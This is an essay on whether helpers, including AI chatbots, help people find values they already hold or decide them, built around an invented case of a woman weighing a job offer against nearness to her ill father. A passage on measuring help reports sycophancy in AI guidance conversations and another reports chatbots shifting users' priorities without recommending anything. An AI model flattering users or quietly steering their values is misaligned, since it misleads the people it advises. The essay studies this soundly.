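# Helping people discover their values and helping them decide their values

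## What it means to find or to decide what matters to you

People facing a hard choice often ask for help from a friend, a counsellor, a priest or, in the last few years, an AI system such as ChatGPT. Often they need information or a plan, but sometimes they have most of the facts and still cannot choose, because they do not know which of the things they care about should count for more. Philosophers and decision researchers have two broad accounts of what it means to help with this difficulty. In one, the person already cares about some things more than others, and a good helper helps them see which. In the other, the person works out what to care about partly by deliberating and choosing, so anyone who helps also shapes the answer.

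How often people bring such questions to AI systems depends on what one counts. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's Claude models from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used a classifier to find those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 6% qualified. Roughly a quarter of these concerned work and career, and 12% concerned relationships. Faisal's *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026) gives a figure of about 15% for ChatGPT, with nearly half of those chats about relationships and other interpersonal problems. This figure is not an official statistic, since it comes from an internal OpenAI document that an employee passed to The New York Times, and the two companies may well define "advice" differently.

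Surveys count people instead of conversations. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research group at Elon University, found in May that 27% of US adults who use the internet turn to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of that group, 39% had used it to think about their career or education, and 31% about major family matters such as whether to have children or where to live. The 39% works out to about one in ten online adults. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey from February, that one in ten adults used chatbots for emotional support, a narrower category, and that about half used no chatbot at all.

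### The terms

Here, a *value* is something a person treats as important in deciding how to live or act, such as independence or loyalty to one's family. A *preference* is more specific and means favouring one option over another, such as this flat over that one. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) argues that people have to build specific preferences out of more basic values as situations come up, because nobody can know in advance what they want in every possible situation.

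Someone can hold two values firmly and still be stuck because the values conflict. They lack a *value priority*, the weight a person gives one value relative to another in a particular judgment. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) point out in *Deflecting the Value Compass* that a person's overall ranking of values usually changes slowly, over years, while the priorities in a single judgment depend much more on context. Those priorities also predict what the person will choose at that moment better than the overall ranking does.

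*Elicitation* is any procedure that uses questions or choices to get a person to state what they value. A 57-item questionnaire is elicitation, and so is a friend asking "What would you regret?"

A *deliberation-supporting AI* is meant to help a person think through a decision without making it for them. Many chatbots can do this, depending on how people use them. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts the personal questions people ask large language models (the systems behind chatbots) by how much of the judgment the user hands over. Someone who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" wants a verdict. Someone who asks what might bear on whether the criticism was fair is using the system as a Deliberator, which explains the considerations and leaves the verdict to the user. For choices about what to do, the paper distinguishes a Decision-maker, which picks an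 option, from a Strategist, which lays out options and their consequences. A deliberation-supporting AI serves as both Deliberator and Strategist.

People seem to ask AI for this kind of help less than they believe they do. Cheng and colleagues studied the donated chat histories of 52 regular users, about 141,000 messages. The Deliberator role ranked second of eight in participants' own reports of how they used AI, but seventh in their actual messages. When asked how they would like an AI to respond to subjective personal questions, 22 participants leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, six leaned towards an AI that tells them what to do, and 24 wanted an equal balance. They answered just after seeing a report on how much they relied on AI, which may have made independence more attractive to them.

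### Two views of what a helper helps with

On the *discovery view*, there is already a fact about what a person values before they reflect, and they may or may not discover it by reflecting.

According to the *construction view*, people form their values, at least in part, by deliberating and choosing. Before they do, there may be no complete set of values to find.

Researchers who design surveys faced this disagreement decades before chatbots. In *Knowing What You Want* (2011), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein question an "article of faith" among people who study judgments of value, that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable and that careful questioning can draw these out without influencing them. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic advised people who run surveys asking the public how much money a wetland or clean groundwater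 is worth to them. They recommended working like architects, who build an expression of value that can withstand criticism, instead of like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there.

Very few people think that anyone has a ready-made preference between every pair of jobs. Someone can accept that people construct preferences on the spot and still hold that they construct them from values they already had, which is roughly what *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* describes. The harder disagreement is over priorities. Someone may have valued both work and family for years, but it doesn't follow that there is a fact about which matters more to them when the two conflict. There is also a middle position between finding and deciding, since a person's values may rule out some answers and leave several open.

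### Moral truth is a separate question

People often confuse this disagreement with an older one about whether there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. Moral realists think there are, and anti-realists think there are not. They might debate, for example, whether adult children owe care to a sick parent regardless of how anyone feels about it. Answering that question would not settle whether a particular woman, before she has thought about it, already cares more about her father than about her career, and knowing which she cares about more would not settle whether she owes him care.

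A moral realist can deny that a person's own values always exist before the person decides on them. She believes that cruelty would still be wrong if everyone approved of it, but she can also think that morality leaves much of life open, including whether to be a nurse or a cellist. She may hold that many people have no ranking of such lives until they make one.

An anti-realist who thinks nothing is right or wrong apart from what people care about can still accept the discovery view, if he believes that what people care about is definite enough for them to be wrong about it. Suppose a man spends ten years chasing promotions and then realises that he mostly wanted his brother's respect. He was mistaken about himself, even if there are no moral truths.

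The remaining combinations are just as consistent. A realist can believe that everyone's values are already settled and that many people's values are bad, and an anti-realist can believe that people make all their values, including the most basic ones.

There is still one connection between moral truth and a person's own values. If she wants above all to care about whatever truly deserves it, and moral realism is right, a good moral argument might teach her about morality and her own values at once. But a helper can't assume that everyone wants this. A helper also can't infer from "there are no moral truths" that a person can't be wrong about herself whatever she chooses, or from "there are moral truths" that her answer is already inside her. Both mistakes are easy to make in a conversation about what matters.

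### Mara's question

In an invented case, an employer in another city offers Mara a better job, with more pay and more responsibility. Her father, who lives near her, is ill. If she moves, she can no longer drop in on him during the week, and if she stays, the employer will hire someone else. She knows the salary, the length of the journey home and what her father's doctors expect, but she still can't decide. So she asks an AI system whether she should care more about the job or about being near her father.

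People face this question in ordinary decisions. For their experiment, Rahman and colleagues took dilemmas from real Reddit posts, one of which involves a more senior, better-paid position in another city and a partner who likes the city where the couple live now. As Cheng and colleagues note, such questions have no answer that everyone would agree on, and the answer depends partly on the user's own values.

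Her "should" is ambiguous, though. She may be asking the moral question of what a daughter owes a sick father. She may want help seeing what she already cares about more. Or she may want help deciding what to care about more.

Suppose first that Mara's helper assumes the answer is already in her. The helper asks which days of the past year she would want to live again. She mentions an afternoon spent fixing her father's fence, then the week when a project she led finally worked. The helper asks her to imagine that she has already turned the job down and to notice what she feels first. She says she feels relief, then some embarrassment about it. "It sounds as though being near your father matters more to you," the helper says, "and that you have known this for a while." If Mara says no, the helper takes this as a sign that the interpretation was wrong and looks again.

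Imagining the decision already made is an old technique, and there is some evidence that it reveals a preference the person already had. Cheng and colleagues cite studies in which people's reactions to a coin toss reflected what they had preferred beforehand.

Now suppose the helper assumes that Mara has not yet decided what matters most to her. The helper still asks about her father and her work, but then tells her that someone with her commitments could endorse either choice, and goes through what each would require of her. Mara objects that she wants to know which one she *really* cares about more. "There may be no answer to that yet," the helper says. "You could decide to give the next two years to your father, and make that what matters most for now." If Mara says no, she is rejecting a proposal rather than correcting a mistake the helper made about her, and the helper asks what she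 would decide instead.

Neither helper tells Mara which option to take, and much of the two conversations could be word for word the same. If the helper is an AI system, the assumption may come from a line in the developers' instructions, or from habits of phrasing that emerged in training and nobody chose, so it need not be something anyone believes.

### What depends on the difference

Whether Mara is finding or deciding what matters to her affects what the helper can truthfully say. "You have known this for a while" is a claim about her past, so the helper needs evidence for it. If she had no priority until this evening, the claim is false, and she may accept it as a discovery instead of making the decision herself. Saying "There may be no answer to that yet" is also risky, because if she has in fact put her father first for years, it could lead her to treat a settled commitment as optional.

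Finding and deciding also call for different kinds of neutrality. A helper who only uncovers existing values can hope to be neutral by leaving them undisturbed. If the conversation helps form the answer, then what comes up first and how long it is discussed also shape that answer, so withholding a recommendation is not enough. The second helper, for instance, needed an example of a decision and picked one that favoured the father. Rahman and colleagues had 150 US adults discuss a stranger's dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, under instructions that named no values and forbade the model to recommend anything. Another 50 read a fixed AI-written text. Afterwards, those who had talked with a model gave personal values, such as achievement, more weight relative to social ones. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger than among the readers, on ratings from one to six, but the difference had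 nearly vanished by the next task. The result applies only loosely to Mara, who is deciding about her own father rather than advising a stranger. Still, even a shift that fades within the hour would matter if she replied to the employer before it faded.

The discovery view offers a fairly clear test of whether influence is acceptable, which is whether it helps Mara see herself accurately. Pointing out that she keeps returning to her father would pass this test. Working on her guilt until she says what the helper expected would fail, because it can leave her with a false belief about what she values. On the construction view, the test doesn't apply where there is nothing yet to be accurate about, so other standards are needed, such as whether Mara could see what the helper was doing and whether she could still have chosen the other answer.

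It is also hard to tell whether the help worked. Anthropic's researchers list what good guidance is and how to measure it among their open questions, and they note that they cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Mara's feeling of being understood is weak evidence, because a system that repeats her first inclination back to her could produce the same feeling. Anthropic found sycophancy, which is telling users what they already think or want to hear, in 9% of guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships.

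If Mara's priority existed before the conversation, a helper's answer can at least be checked against it. Two competent helpers who asked their questions in a different order ought to reach the same answer, and if they don't, one of them has made a mistake. If she settles her priority during the conversation, the two could reach different answers without either having failed. Asking her a year later whether she stands by her choice would not be a reliable check, because people grow into their choices. She might sincerely say that she had always known what mattered to her, whether she had moved or stayed.

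## The case that values are there to be found

People sometimes find out that they were wrong about what they cared about. A woman leaves teaching for a better salary and misses the classroom more than she enjoys the money. A man who thought he was indifferent to his parents' house sells it and grieves for months. Such people usually say that they had been wrong about themselves rather than that their values changed when they found out, and people who hold the discovery view accept that explanation.

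### The experience of having been wrong

People sometimes feel lasting regret about a choice that they see as untrue to themselves. This wouldn't happen if people simply grew into whatever they chose, so it suggests that something in them never fitted the choice. Being surprised by one's own answer is similar evidence. If Mara expects to put the job first and is startled to hear herself talk only about her father, her answer probably didn't come from her idea of what she ought to say.

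Neither is conclusive. Someone who regrets taking a job because the new employer went bankrupt has learned nothing about her own values. Values also change, and a person can mistake a recent change for something she had always felt. The argument from regret is strongest when things turned out as expected and the person showed signs of doubt beforehand, such as putting off signing the contract for weeks.

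The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought people could also compare their own conflicting answers and tell which was more truly theirs. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, published emails in which Kahneman describes an informal test of this. He asked people whether they would buy another theatre ticket after losing one, and whether they would buy a ticket at all after losing the same amount in cash. People who started with the lost ticket often said they wouldn't buy, then switched to buying when they reached the lost cash. People who started with the lost cash said they would buy and kept that answer for the lost ticket. Both orders ended in the same answer, as one would expect if people had an answer to find.

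Kahneman didn't think this always happens. Many people choose differently between the same public health programmes when they are described by lives lost instead of lives saved, and have no sense of which choice is theirs. Kahneman called them "dumbfounded". Sugden, an economist, doubts that people think in terms of a true self as often as Kahneman supposed, or that they consistently identify it with their calmer moments.

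### Truths about what is worth caring about

Moral realists think that reflection can track truths about what deserves our care. Erdur, in *Moral Realism and the Incompletability of Morality*, describes their core claim as being that almost any ethical question has a correct answer "out there" awaiting discovery, including whether a great career is enough for a good life. The main motive for realism is that people take such questions very seriously, which would seem pointless if there were nothing to get right. When Mara asks what should matter more to her, she may not be looking for a report of her current feelings.

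These truths can still depend on what human beings are like. Van Norden (2014), in *Anthropocentric Realism about Values*, compares values to poisons. Nothing is poisonous from the standpoint of pure physics, and a gas that poisons people may not harm plants, but whether it poisons people doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Likewise, what is worth caring about may depend on human needs and limits but not on what any person or culture endorses. Van Norden adds that we can't fully appreciate the values in ways of life we haven't lived, which is one more reason to expect mistakes.

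Realism may settle very little for someone in Mara's position, though. Van Norden also holds that many different lives are equally worthwhile, and Erdur notes that leading realists accept that some moral questions have no objective answer. Even when there is an answer, Mara may not learn from it what she already values.

Erdur also has a moral objection. If every correct answer arrived by telegraph as soon as you asked, you could learn whether to help someone who was begging you for help without looking at them. Erdur thinks getting answers this way would leave out an essential part of morality, paying attention to other people and to the situation. The objection gives a reason to worry about a helper that gives Mara a verdict, even a true one, but it doesn't show that there are no correct answers.

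### What a better-informed you would want

On a second version of the discovery view, the truth about your values depends on you, but you may not know it yet. Philosophers look for that truth in your *idealised values*, meaning what you would value after careful, fully informed reflection. The best-known model is the ideal advisor in Railton (1986), *Moral Realism*.

Railton begins with what people want. Wants often rest on ignorance or confusion, as hindsight shows, so wanting a thing doesn't make it good for the person who wants it. Railton therefore imagines a version of an actual person, A, who has complete knowledge of her own psychology, history and circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination and no faults in her reasoning about means and ends. He calls this version A+. We then ask what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find herself in A's place. What A+ wants for herself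 would be the wrong guide because her needs differ from A's. For example, A+ has no use for more information, but she may well want A to get some.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which he can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how little Lonnie feels like drinking clear fluids, and would still want him to want them. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus favours them. Those facts hold before anyone consults an advisor, so learning what is good for Lonnie counts as discovery.

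Michael Smith's related theory is about reasons for action. It holds, roughly, that you have reason to do what you would want yourself to do if you were fully rational. Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, classes this theory as a subjectivist form of naturalism. Smith also expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in the same circumstances. Railton makes no such assumption about what is good for each person, and allows that people may differ even in what is good for them for its own sake.

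Railton was explaining what is *good for* a person, not what she *values*, and people can value things that are bad for them. Extending his account to values means saying that Mara's real priority is the one she would want herself to have if she knew more and thought clearly. Suppose she thinks her father depends on her weekday visits, but he finds them tiring and would rather she came for one long weekend a month. Her informed self would know this and might weigh the job differently.

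One difficulty is that A+ might not give a single answer. Railton accepts that she might find several sets of wants equally appealing, which would leave Mara with more than one best option. He also suggests that we could work out what A+ wants by correcting A's beliefs a few at a time, provided the order doesn't affect the result, which he admits is a big "if". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that different ways of idealising the same person can lead to different values.

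It is also unclear why the wishes of an imaginary advisor should matter to the actual person. Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's account either has difficulty explaining this or becomes circular. Railton's own answer is that if you doubt whether you should want something, learning that you would still want it with full information would ease the doubt, and learning that you wouldn't would deepen it. He grants that this may be "merely psychological". That may be enough for a helper, because someone who asks for help is usually already in doubt.

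### Settled priorities and unreliable reports

In psychologists' and economists' version, which needs no imaginary advisor, people already have fairly stable priorities but report them with some error, much as a cheap bathroom scale gives a slightly wrong reading of a person's real weight.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the best-known map of such priorities. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) lists ten basic values and arranges them in a circle, so that values close together are easy to pursue at once and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (achievement and power) lies opposite self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement. Mara's job offer appeals mainly to achievement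 and her father's illness to benevolence, so she is torn between opposite sides of the circle.

Schwartz holds that each person's values form an ordered system of priorities. He also thinks people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions and notice them mainly when a choice would serve one value at the expense of another. If so, Mara could have had a priority for years and never needed to state it.

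There is good evidence that people's answers about values have some structure. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch gave 53,472 people a questionnaire based on a later version of the theory, which has 19 narrower values. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 reliably in the vast majority of groups. People differ most in how they rank the values, and *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* uses two long-term German panel studies to examine whether those rankings last. But even a reliable, lasting ranking wouldn't show how much weight someone would give a promotion against a weekly visit, because that depends so much on context.

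The economist Charles Plott proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis* in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people have coherent preferences but often choose badly when a task is unfamiliar, and that with enough practice, feedback and reason to care about the result, their choices come to match what they wanted all along. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) give an everyday example in *Preference Discovery*. One of the three was sure she would dislike celeriac, but liked it when she finally tried it. They also cite an experiment on a well-known inconsistency in how people choose between gambles. Repeating the choices made no difference by itself, but people became more consistent when they saw the results.

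Delaney and colleagues then simulated this kind of learning with 646 people online. Participants spent a budget on imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit had a fixed value for each person, but participants saw only a rough guess at it until they bought one. They reversed their choices mostly in the early rounds, and by the end they had learned most but not all of the values. They also became too pessimistic about the fruits they hadn't tried, because they tended to buy the fruits they overrated, which corrected the guess, and to avoid the ones they underrated. The experimenters assigned the values, so the experiment can't show that real people have hidden preferences, but it does show that people who have them could make steady choices for years without discovering them all.

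Other experiments count against Plott. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, had 200 people taste vinegar mixed with Lucozade, a soft drink, and then say how much money they would want to drink more. They did this six times, in 32 separate markets, and saw the market price after each round. If they had been discovering settled preferences, the average should have stayed about the same across markets. Instead, people's answers moved towards the price in their own market, and the markets drifted apart. Differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in the first round and 57% in the last. Within a single market, the answers drew together, which could have been mistaken for people learning what they wanted. Sugden reports that he and his colleagues also found inconsistent choices that often persisted despite experience and real incentives.

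The vinegar experiment is strong evidence that people don't already have a price in mind for every unfamiliar drink. It is much weaker evidence against Mara having a settled priority between work and family, since she has had decades to form one. But Plott's idea works best when people can make a choice repeatedly and compare the results, and Mara can't do that with moving away from her sick father.

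### How a helper would look for them

A helper who accepts the discovery view should first correct the person's false beliefs. Lonnie could have examined his craving for milk at length without learning that he was dehydrated. Before asking Mara what she feels, the helper should find out whether she has asked her father what he wants, and whether the employer would let her work from home on Fridays.

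The helper should also ask the same thing in more than one way, when Mara is calm and has time. "What would you lose by moving?" may bring a different answer from "What would you gain by staying?" If her answer reverses with the wording, the helper shouldn't tell her that either reply shows what she values. Comparing what she says with what she has done also helps. If she says that her career comes first but has twice turned down a transfer, the helper can ask why, since her reasons may have had nothing to do with her father.

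Mara can learn some things only by trying them. If she has never lived far from her father, her low opinion of that life deserves less trust than her opinion of the life she has. She may be undervaluing what she hasn't tried, just as the participants undervalued fruits they hadn't bought. Two weeks in the other city might teach her more than another hour of questions.

Asking questions can disturb what the helper wants to measure. Railton notes that giving people information, or merely getting them to reflect on their preferences, tends to affect the preferences they express. He doesn't think this shows that there is nothing to measure. As a precaution, the helper can have Mara write down her first answer before a long conversation begins, so that she can see later whether her answer changed and ask herself why.

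### Overriding people for the sake of their true self

If people can be wrong about their own values, someone else may claim to know those values better and overrule them. *Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe, 2023) examines this with a partly fictional case. Mr. R. is paralysed from the neck down after a riding accident and needs a ventilator to breathe. A few days later, with full capacity to decide, he asks his doctors to disconnect it. Two years earlier he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would not prefer death in any condition. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse his request because he is not himself.

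Ben-Moshe calls this *constitutive internal paternalism*. The intern would override Mr. R. for his own good, and the standard for calling him mistaken would be the judgments of his own true or ideal self. The true self consists of his stable core judgments, and the evidence for it lies mostly in his past. The ideal self is who he would be if he were more coherent or could imagine his options more fully. The ideal self might be relevant if he wanted to die at once but also wanted, more than anything, to see his son get married next year. By contrast, a doctor who gives a Jehovah's Witness a blood transfusion because society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken is not relying on the patient's own judgments.

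Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify than the doctor's kind. That makes it dangerous, because anyone who wants to overrule a person has a reason to present their own opinion as that person's deeper one.

A defender of the discovery view can reply that a person's being wrong about something doesn't entitle someone else to make the decision. Railton expects people to be generally better judges of their own interests than third parties. Ben-Moshe argues that paternalism is easiest to justify when the person could come to accept the standard through deliberation, without a nonrational conversion. Doctors who act paternalistically should know the patient well or rely on people who do, deliberate with the patient at length, and keep explaining themselves to others who can hold them to account. If Mr. R. still wants to die after talking his situation through over an extended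 period, they should concede that this may be what he really values. Ben-Moshe also warns that a patient may never have had a core commitment on the matter, and accepts that the risks of allowing such paternalism may outweigh the benefits.

These conditions reduce the danger without removing it, because doctors have to act on a prediction about what Mr. R. *could* accept before he has accepted it. A helper who only talks to Mara can't keep her in town, but can treat each "no" as resistance and keep pressing. By Ben-Moshe's point about when to concede, the helper should let an interpretation go once she has considered and rejected it, especially if the helper is an AI system that has known her for only an hour.

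### If introspection is unreliable

Another objection is that people may be too poor at introspection to find their values. Delaney and colleagues cite research in which people failed to predict changes in their own tastes and systematically misjudged how happy they would be. Railton goes further and thinks it is not unusual for people to live a normal life without ever recognising some of their most fundamental interests. If he is right, Mara's sincere answer to a careful question could still be wrong, and she might never find out.

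The defender can answer that introspection is only one source of evidence. People seem fairly good at predicting their reactions to familiar, immediate experiences, according to other work that Delaney and colleagues cite. Mara may therefore be right about how a Wednesday evening with her father feels, even if she is wrong about how she will feel in five years. Her past choices are also evidence. Lonnie learns to want clear fluids by drinking some 7-Up by chance and feeling better, without working out why. Other people's reports, such as those of Mr. R.'s wife, count too. Some researchers also hope to build preference predictors, programs that estimate what a patient would choose when the patient can't say.

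All of this evidence has weaknesses. Mara may have turned down the transfers because she was afraid of change, and her sister may say that family comes first because that is true of the sister. Still, if Mara's calm answers, her past choices and the people who know her all point to her father, there is a good case that he already came first. If they conflict, a defender can say that the fact is hard to find and that more evidence would help. But if the conflict remains after a great deal more evidence, it gets harder to say what the undiscovered fact about her would be.

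## The case that values are made by deciding

Suppose Mara has done what a defender of the discovery view would advise. She has asked her father what he wants, spent two weeks in the other city and thought about why she turned down those transfers, but she still can't say which matters more to her. On the construction view, there may be no answer until she decides, in which case more searching won't help.

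### Options that are on a par

In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) considers choices such as one between careers in accounting and skydiving. Each is better in some respects, but it's hard to say which is better overall. Chang thinks such options can be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. Some philosophers think instead that one career must be better, or the two equally good, even if we can't tell which. Others think the careers can't be compared at all, or that "better" is too vague a word to give an answer here. All of these philosophers assume that if two things can be compared, either one is better or they are equally good.

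She starts with the *small-improvement argument*, which she takes from earlier philosophers, including Joseph Raz. Suppose that neither a particular career as a corporate lawyer nor one as a philosopher seems better than the other. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's pay makes the legal career better than it was, but it still doesn't seem better than the philosopher's. If the two careers had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other. Since the extra pay didn't do that, the careers were not equally good.

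Chang says the argument works whether such comparisons are objective or only reflect someone's preferences, so it applies to what Mara cares about. If the employer offered another $1,000 and she felt just as stuck, she probably wasn't indifferent between going and staying.

Someone who is unmoved by an extra $1,000 might just be unsure which of the two options she prefers. Chang answers with an example about taste. You can judge that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse to you than a cup of jasmine tea, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. You know how both drinks taste to you, so it's hard to see what you could be missing. Chang also imagines a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for this conclusion,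 not just a lack of evidence that one is better.

The coffee example is convincing, but Mara is less of an authority on her deepest priorities than on how a drink tastes to her. The argument shows that she could care about two things without ranking one above the other or caring about them equally, but not that she does.

To show that such options are comparable, Chang uses a *chaining argument*. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they aren't equally creative either. Imagine a line of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a very bad sculptor called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang holds that one small change can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including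 Michelangelo.

In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", much as one can "prove" that a single grain of sand is a heap by removing grains one at a time. Boot rejects Chang's premise about small changes and sides with Raz, who thought such options incomparable. Mara's helper doesn't have to settle this, because there is no hidden ranking for her to find whether the options are on a par or incomparable. The dispute matters more for what she can do next, because Chang thinks people can justify a choice only between options they can compare.

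### Making a reason by committing to something

If Mara's reasons don't favour either option, she needs some way to choose other than tossing a coin. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, argues that people can give themselves new reasons. In one example, Harry wants to see a Broadway show and is $50 short. You have no particular reason to give him the money if he is the barista who serves you every morning, but you may have one if he is your partner. Chang thinks this reason comes from your commitment to him. Committing to him involves willing that his interests count as reasons for you, and under the right conditions, willing this makes it true.

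Committing differs from promising in that you can commit to someone, or to writing a book, without anyone else knowing. A promise also relies on an existing rule that people who make promises have reason to keep them, whereas Chang denies that commitments merely trigger existing reasons in this way. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), Chang uses the same idea to explain why one person has most reason to work on Wall Street and another to teach or go scuba diving. These differences seem to express who people are, and she doubts that passive facts about their psychology can account for them.

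Chang claims only that *some* reasons come from the will. In her examples, a person has reasons to go either way and could rationally commit or not. Mara's case could be like this, since she already has reasons both to stay near her father and to take the job. If she commits to looking after him, his needs will carry more weight for her than they did before, and staying may become what she has most reason to do.

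People can also commit themselves without noticing. In one of Chang's examples, a couple live together for some years, and one partner's long-term plans increasingly involve the other, until she would give him a kidney. She has resolved that he is "the one", but never consciously. Mara may have done something similar during her father's illness. If so, a helper who asks about the past year could find a real priority, even though Mara made it herself.

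Chang admits in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that the power to make something a reason by willing it seems mysterious. Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, argues that Chang's account can't explain how an act of will alone could do this. He suggests that people who commit themselves hold themselves accountable, and so owe it to themselves to follow through. This is less mysterious, but it needs an explanation of why Mara couldn't release herself from her commitment the next morning. On both accounts, Mara's decision changes what she has reason to do.

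### Which ideal self?

A defender of the discovery view might say that Mara doesn't need to create anything, because her real priority is the one she would have if she were fully informed and thought carefully. Carlsmith once treated a view like this as his best guess about ethics, but later came to doubt that it could do what he wanted.

Carlsmith begins with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose program contains the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. We could make Clippy cleverer and check at each stage that its goal hadn't changed, but we wouldn't need the ideal Clippy to learn what the robot values, because we could read its program. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such record of their values. Their wants, habits and principles are tangled, and idealising them is supposed to produce an answer. So there is no separate list of a person's values that anyone could use to check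 whether the idealising went well.

There are many ways to work out what an ideal version of you would value, and they may give different answers. Suppose you think of yourself as an altruist and learn that a certain novel would turn you into an egoist, though it contains no lies or logical mistakes. Would your ideal self read it? You might call its effect brainwashing before you read it, but afterwards you would say that it had opened your eyes.

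One way to choose between the procedures is to require full information. This corrects ordinary mistakes, such as drinking petrol because you think it's gin. But Carlsmith sees no reason why knowing all the facts should tell you how to weigh two things you care about for their own sake, if knowing some of them can't. People might also end up with different values depending on which facts they learned first. If we also require the ideal self to be calm or empathetic, we have to say why calm is better than passion, and any answer relies on values.

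We could let the actual person choose the procedure instead. But people are often as divided about how to reflect as about what to value, and some would choose to stop thinking before they had learned much. If we say they would choose better once idealised, we have to say how they should be idealised, which was the original question. The resulting self's approval of the process that produced it doesn't justify that process, because a thoroughly brainwashed person might approve of the brainwashing.

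Carlsmith concludes that someone who wants guidance from an ideal self has to decide which one to listen to. That decision draws on the values she has now and partly settles what they will be. He thinks this would be so even if every sensible procedure gave the same result. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

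The argument assumes that there are no independent truths about value, so a moral realist can object that the right procedure is whichever one best tracks those truths. The argument is also much stronger against deferring to a distant, godlike self than to a slightly better-informed one. Carlsmith is happy to defer to the latter, and to improve on it in small steps that each earlier version would trust. He also expects that hardly any of his possible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. When the helper tells Mara that her father finds weekday visits tiring, she can see that this matters without a theory of ideal selves.

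Once she knows the facts, she still has to weigh her career against her father. A lot then depends on Carlsmith's assumption that people have nothing like Clippy's written goal, which he acknowledges is disputable. Philosophers can't settle that by argument alone, and decision researchers have studied it since the 1970s.

### Questions that help make the answer

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein called values *labile* when people's answers about them change easily with how the question is asked. They thought this happens when an issue is complex and unfamiliar, so that people don't yet know what they want. *Knowing What You Want* describes how questions can then confuse people, suggest that one reply is correct, or make a vague opinion look clear and extreme. Someone guided by these answers may act when it would be wiser to wait. The researchers thought there may be no substitute for a conversation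 in which the questioner admits to helping create the answer, but they warned that even the greatest care might not remove every inconsistency.

An experiment that Gregory and colleagues describe shows that people can have firm views about which deaths are more serious without having a set value for those deaths in money. People judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society by saying how many times better or worse it was than a loss of money. One group compared each death with a loss of $1,000,000 and another with a loss of $10,000. For a death caused by alcohol, the average answer was 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second. The groups agreed closely on which deaths were more serious, but the amounts of money their answers implied differed by a factor of about a hundred.

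This experiment fits both views. People seem to have had real opinions about which deaths were worse, which careful questioning found, but they don't seem to have had a price in mind. If Mara is like them, she may be quite sure that she values both her work and her father, and that some visits matter more than others, without having any rate at which she would trade visits for promotions.

Gregory and colleagues proposed standards for the survey process, because they concluded that a survey can't be judged by whether it finds a price that already existed. A good method should cover the different things people value about a lake or a forest, and avoid questions that many people refuse to answer. It should leave out irrelevant considerations, keep facts separate from values, and focus on the decision that needs to be made. For example, if a factory has polluted a lake, researchers shouldn't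 ask residents what they would pay to clean it up, because the factory is responsible.

Their own method has four steps. An analyst first asks groups of affected people what matters to them about the lake, such as clean beaches or fishing jobs, while scientists supply the facts. The groups then score the possible outcomes and weigh them against each other. The analyst combines the scores into a total and finally changes the numbers to see which ones affect the result. Along the way, the analyst checks whether the answers are consistent. Someone who says improvement A is worth twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, should agree that A is worth eight times as much as C.

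Gregory and colleagues think every method, including theirs, affects people's values. Theirs has the advantage of leaving a record, which lets others see which considerations people took into account and how much weight they gave them. The record would also help Mara if she came back to the question in a month, because she could see whether anything had changed and where.

### A building code for preferences

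If people build preferences, some ways of building them should be sounder than others. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) proposed a "building code" that pairs faults that can occur in the process with guidelines for reducing them. *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* (Carenini and Poole, 2002) summarises the code's aim as preferences that come from thorough thinking, are transparent, and took effort in proportion to the question's importance.

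One critical fault is that people avoid trade-offs. Mara may find it unpleasant even to compare her father's company with a salary. She could escape the comparison by ruling out any job more than an hour away, without asking what she would be giving up. The code offers two remedies for this:

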